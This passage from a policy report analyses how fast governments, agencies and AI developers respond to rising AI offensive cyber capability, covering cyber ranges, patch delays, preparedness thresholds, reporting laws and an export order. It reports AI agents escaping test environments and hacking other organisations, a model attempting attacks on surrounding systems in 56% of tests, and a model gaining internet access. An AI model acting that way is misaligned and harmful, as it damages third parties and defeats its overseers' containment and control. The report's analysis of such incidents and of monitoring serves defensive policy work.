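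More staff would solve part of this problem. If AISI started a new range every month, it could finish one every month, even if each took five months to build. AISI has built several harder ranges since April. But a range that takes five months to build would still reflect what its designers expected when they started, and AISI estimates that time horizons double in slightly less than five months. Designers therefore have to aim well beyond what current models can do, without knowing how far.

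Defensive agencies also need access to the models. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the US National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute could use a leading model that competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, but CISA, which helps protect civilian agencies and infrastructure, could not. Axios also reports that US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, first had dedicated funding for AI in 2026, after years of preparation in the Pentagon and Congress.

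### Warnings from the security agencies

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cyber security agencies jointly warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). Many organisations review their risks once a year. At AISI's rate, time horizons would grow 5.9-fold between reviews.

The agency heads told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, replace unsupported technology, limit who can reach critical systems and rehearse for break-ins. They acknowledged that none of this advice was new. Lack of knowledge is therefore probably not the main obstacle, and another warning may achieve little unless it comes with money or a deadline.

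The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to AISI's results on 1 December, the day they were published. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that the progress of leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk, expose less to the internet and patch within hours. To follow this advice, organisations would have to patch many times faster than the 43-day median.

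Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, argued in September that defenders also have less freedom than attackers to use AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon cited security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker can let an agent act freely and accept some mistakes, but a hospital harms itself if its agent wrongly shuts down a patient-record system. People at the hospital therefore have to agree beforehand on what the agent may do.

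By September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. The expected wave had still not arrived in November, when the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the months ahead. He said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

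This is the best evidence so far against the fifth premise. Defenders may be fixing flaws before attackers can use them, and attackers may also not yet have the models that would make a difference. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, the first ones as capable as Astra will appear between about January and April 2027. Attack figures after that will be a much better test of whether defenders are keeping up.

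### Thresholds set in advance

A developer can save time by deciding beforehand what it will do when a model reaches a certain level of ability. OpenAI published a plan of this kind, its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The second-highest level of cyber risk is "High", and the highest is "Critical". A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI set out again in August 2026:

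- It can find zero-days "of all severity levels" and build working exploits for them, without human help, in many hardened systems that matter in the real world.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of testing. The company promised to use isolated test environments, restrict access to networks and tools, protect the model better against theft, and monitor Astra's reasoning and actions, including during training. It also promised to work with government agencies on testing.

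On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating but judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. The safeguards had to guard against people misusing the model and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. To test the second, OpenAI recreated conditions like those before the Hugging Face intrusion. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI already knew to look for this kind of misbehaviour.

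OpenAI released Astra later in September. OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, describes monitoring of the model's full work, an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it, and stricter refusals for users OpenAI considers a higher risk.

The threshold worked as intended, leading OpenAI to act before it had a firm answer. But Sol, released in July, was only High, so OpenAI's models moved up a level in a single generation, and OpenAI learned this from a model it had already trained. It then paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements, which implies that some work had begun under weaker ones.

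OpenAI could make up for the short notice by delaying the release, but organisations outside the company could not. They had about a month between the first notice and the release, less than the median time to fix a single exploited flaw.

An earlier alarm would give everyone more time. Suppose the necessary safeguards take three months to prepare and time horizons double every 4.7 months. The alarm should go off when a model's time horizon reaches about 64% of the dangerous level. This works if progress follows the trend, but a jump can carry a model past both the alarm and the dangerous level at once. The gap between Sol and Astra on Zero Energy suggests that a jump that large is realistic.

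Words such as "many" and "hardened" also leave room for judgement, as Irregular and OpenAI showed when they reached different verdicts on Astra. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but a developer under commercial pressure could choose the less cautious one, since it grades its own model.

### Laws and investigations

Laws take much longer to write than company policies, but they apply whether or not a company agrees with them. Several laws now set deadlines for reporting incidents.

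| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced AI models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | 24 hours for a first warning that attackers are using a flaw, 72 hours for a fuller report |

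The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained administrator-level access within hours, so no reporting deadline in the table would have stopped them. Reports can still help other potential victims, but a developer's deadline starts only once the developer knows about the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, so a 72-hour rule for AI developers would not have produced an earlier warning.

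The Cyber Resilience Act may do more for security in the long run, because it will also require makers to build products securely and supply security updates. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022, the reporting rules took effect in September 2026, and most of the others will follow in December 2027. Part of that wait gives makers time to redesign their products, so faster lawmaking could not have removed all of it.

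Regulators can respond slowly even when they have the legal power to act. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within the month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Hugging Face intrusion had happened almost five months earlier. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act, which could delay a response further.

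### When institutions have moved fast

The US government has shown that it can act within days. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent the order in a letter and cited national security. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an export control directive and an escalation in the use of such controls.

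The order restricted access by each user's nationality rather than location. To make sure it complied, Anthropic shut both models down for every customer, including Americans, whom the order did not require it to cut off. Defenders lost access too. Two weeks later, according to Fortune (2026), the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards.

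The episode lasted 18 days, far less time than any legislative process takes. Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reported that some supporters and some opponents of AI regulation criticised the order. If the government had prepared a list of approved defenders instead of improvising, those defenders might have kept access to a tool that helps them find flaws before attackers do.

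OpenAI has also stopped work at short notice. It halted one large training run after the Hugging Face intrusion and did not restart it until 28 August. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains these models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

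Government testers have kept up with releases too. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, and AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 before anyone could download it. The fifth premise is therefore too broad, because a few companies and agencies can respond faster than models improve, particularly when the response is to stop, restrict or test something. The premise is much more plausible for responses that need thousands of organisations to change their systems. A pause at one laboratory gives those organisations little extra time unless other developers pause too.

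### Which delays could shrink

Delays caused by slow decisions are the easiest to shorten, because they have no physical cause. Congress could secure the CVE programme's funding in one vote, and the US government could have given CISA access to a model as quickly as it did the National Security Agency. Governments and companies can also make decisions before they need them, as OpenAI did with its thresholds. For example, an agency could decide now which systems its staff may shut down in an emergency without further approval.

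Staff shortages take longer to fix, but AI can help with some of them. Suppose a model drafted the details for each entry in the National Vulnerability Database, and an analyst could check a draft in a quarter of the time it now takes to write one. The team that handled 42,000 entries in 2025 could then handle 168,000 a year, more than enough for the roughly 100,000 flaws disclosed by mid-November 2026. NIST is developing automated systems but has not published results that show how realistic such a gain is. Zero Energy needed outside specialists, who are harder to replace, but models could probably do some of the routine work of setting up a simulated network.

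Delays caused by physical limits are the hardest to shorten, even when a patch is urgent. The Five Eyes agencies single out operational systems with long update cycles, such as the computers that run factories and power stations. If a plant can safely stop its machines only once every six months, a patch will wait three months on average, even if AI writes it in a minute and the manager approves it at once.
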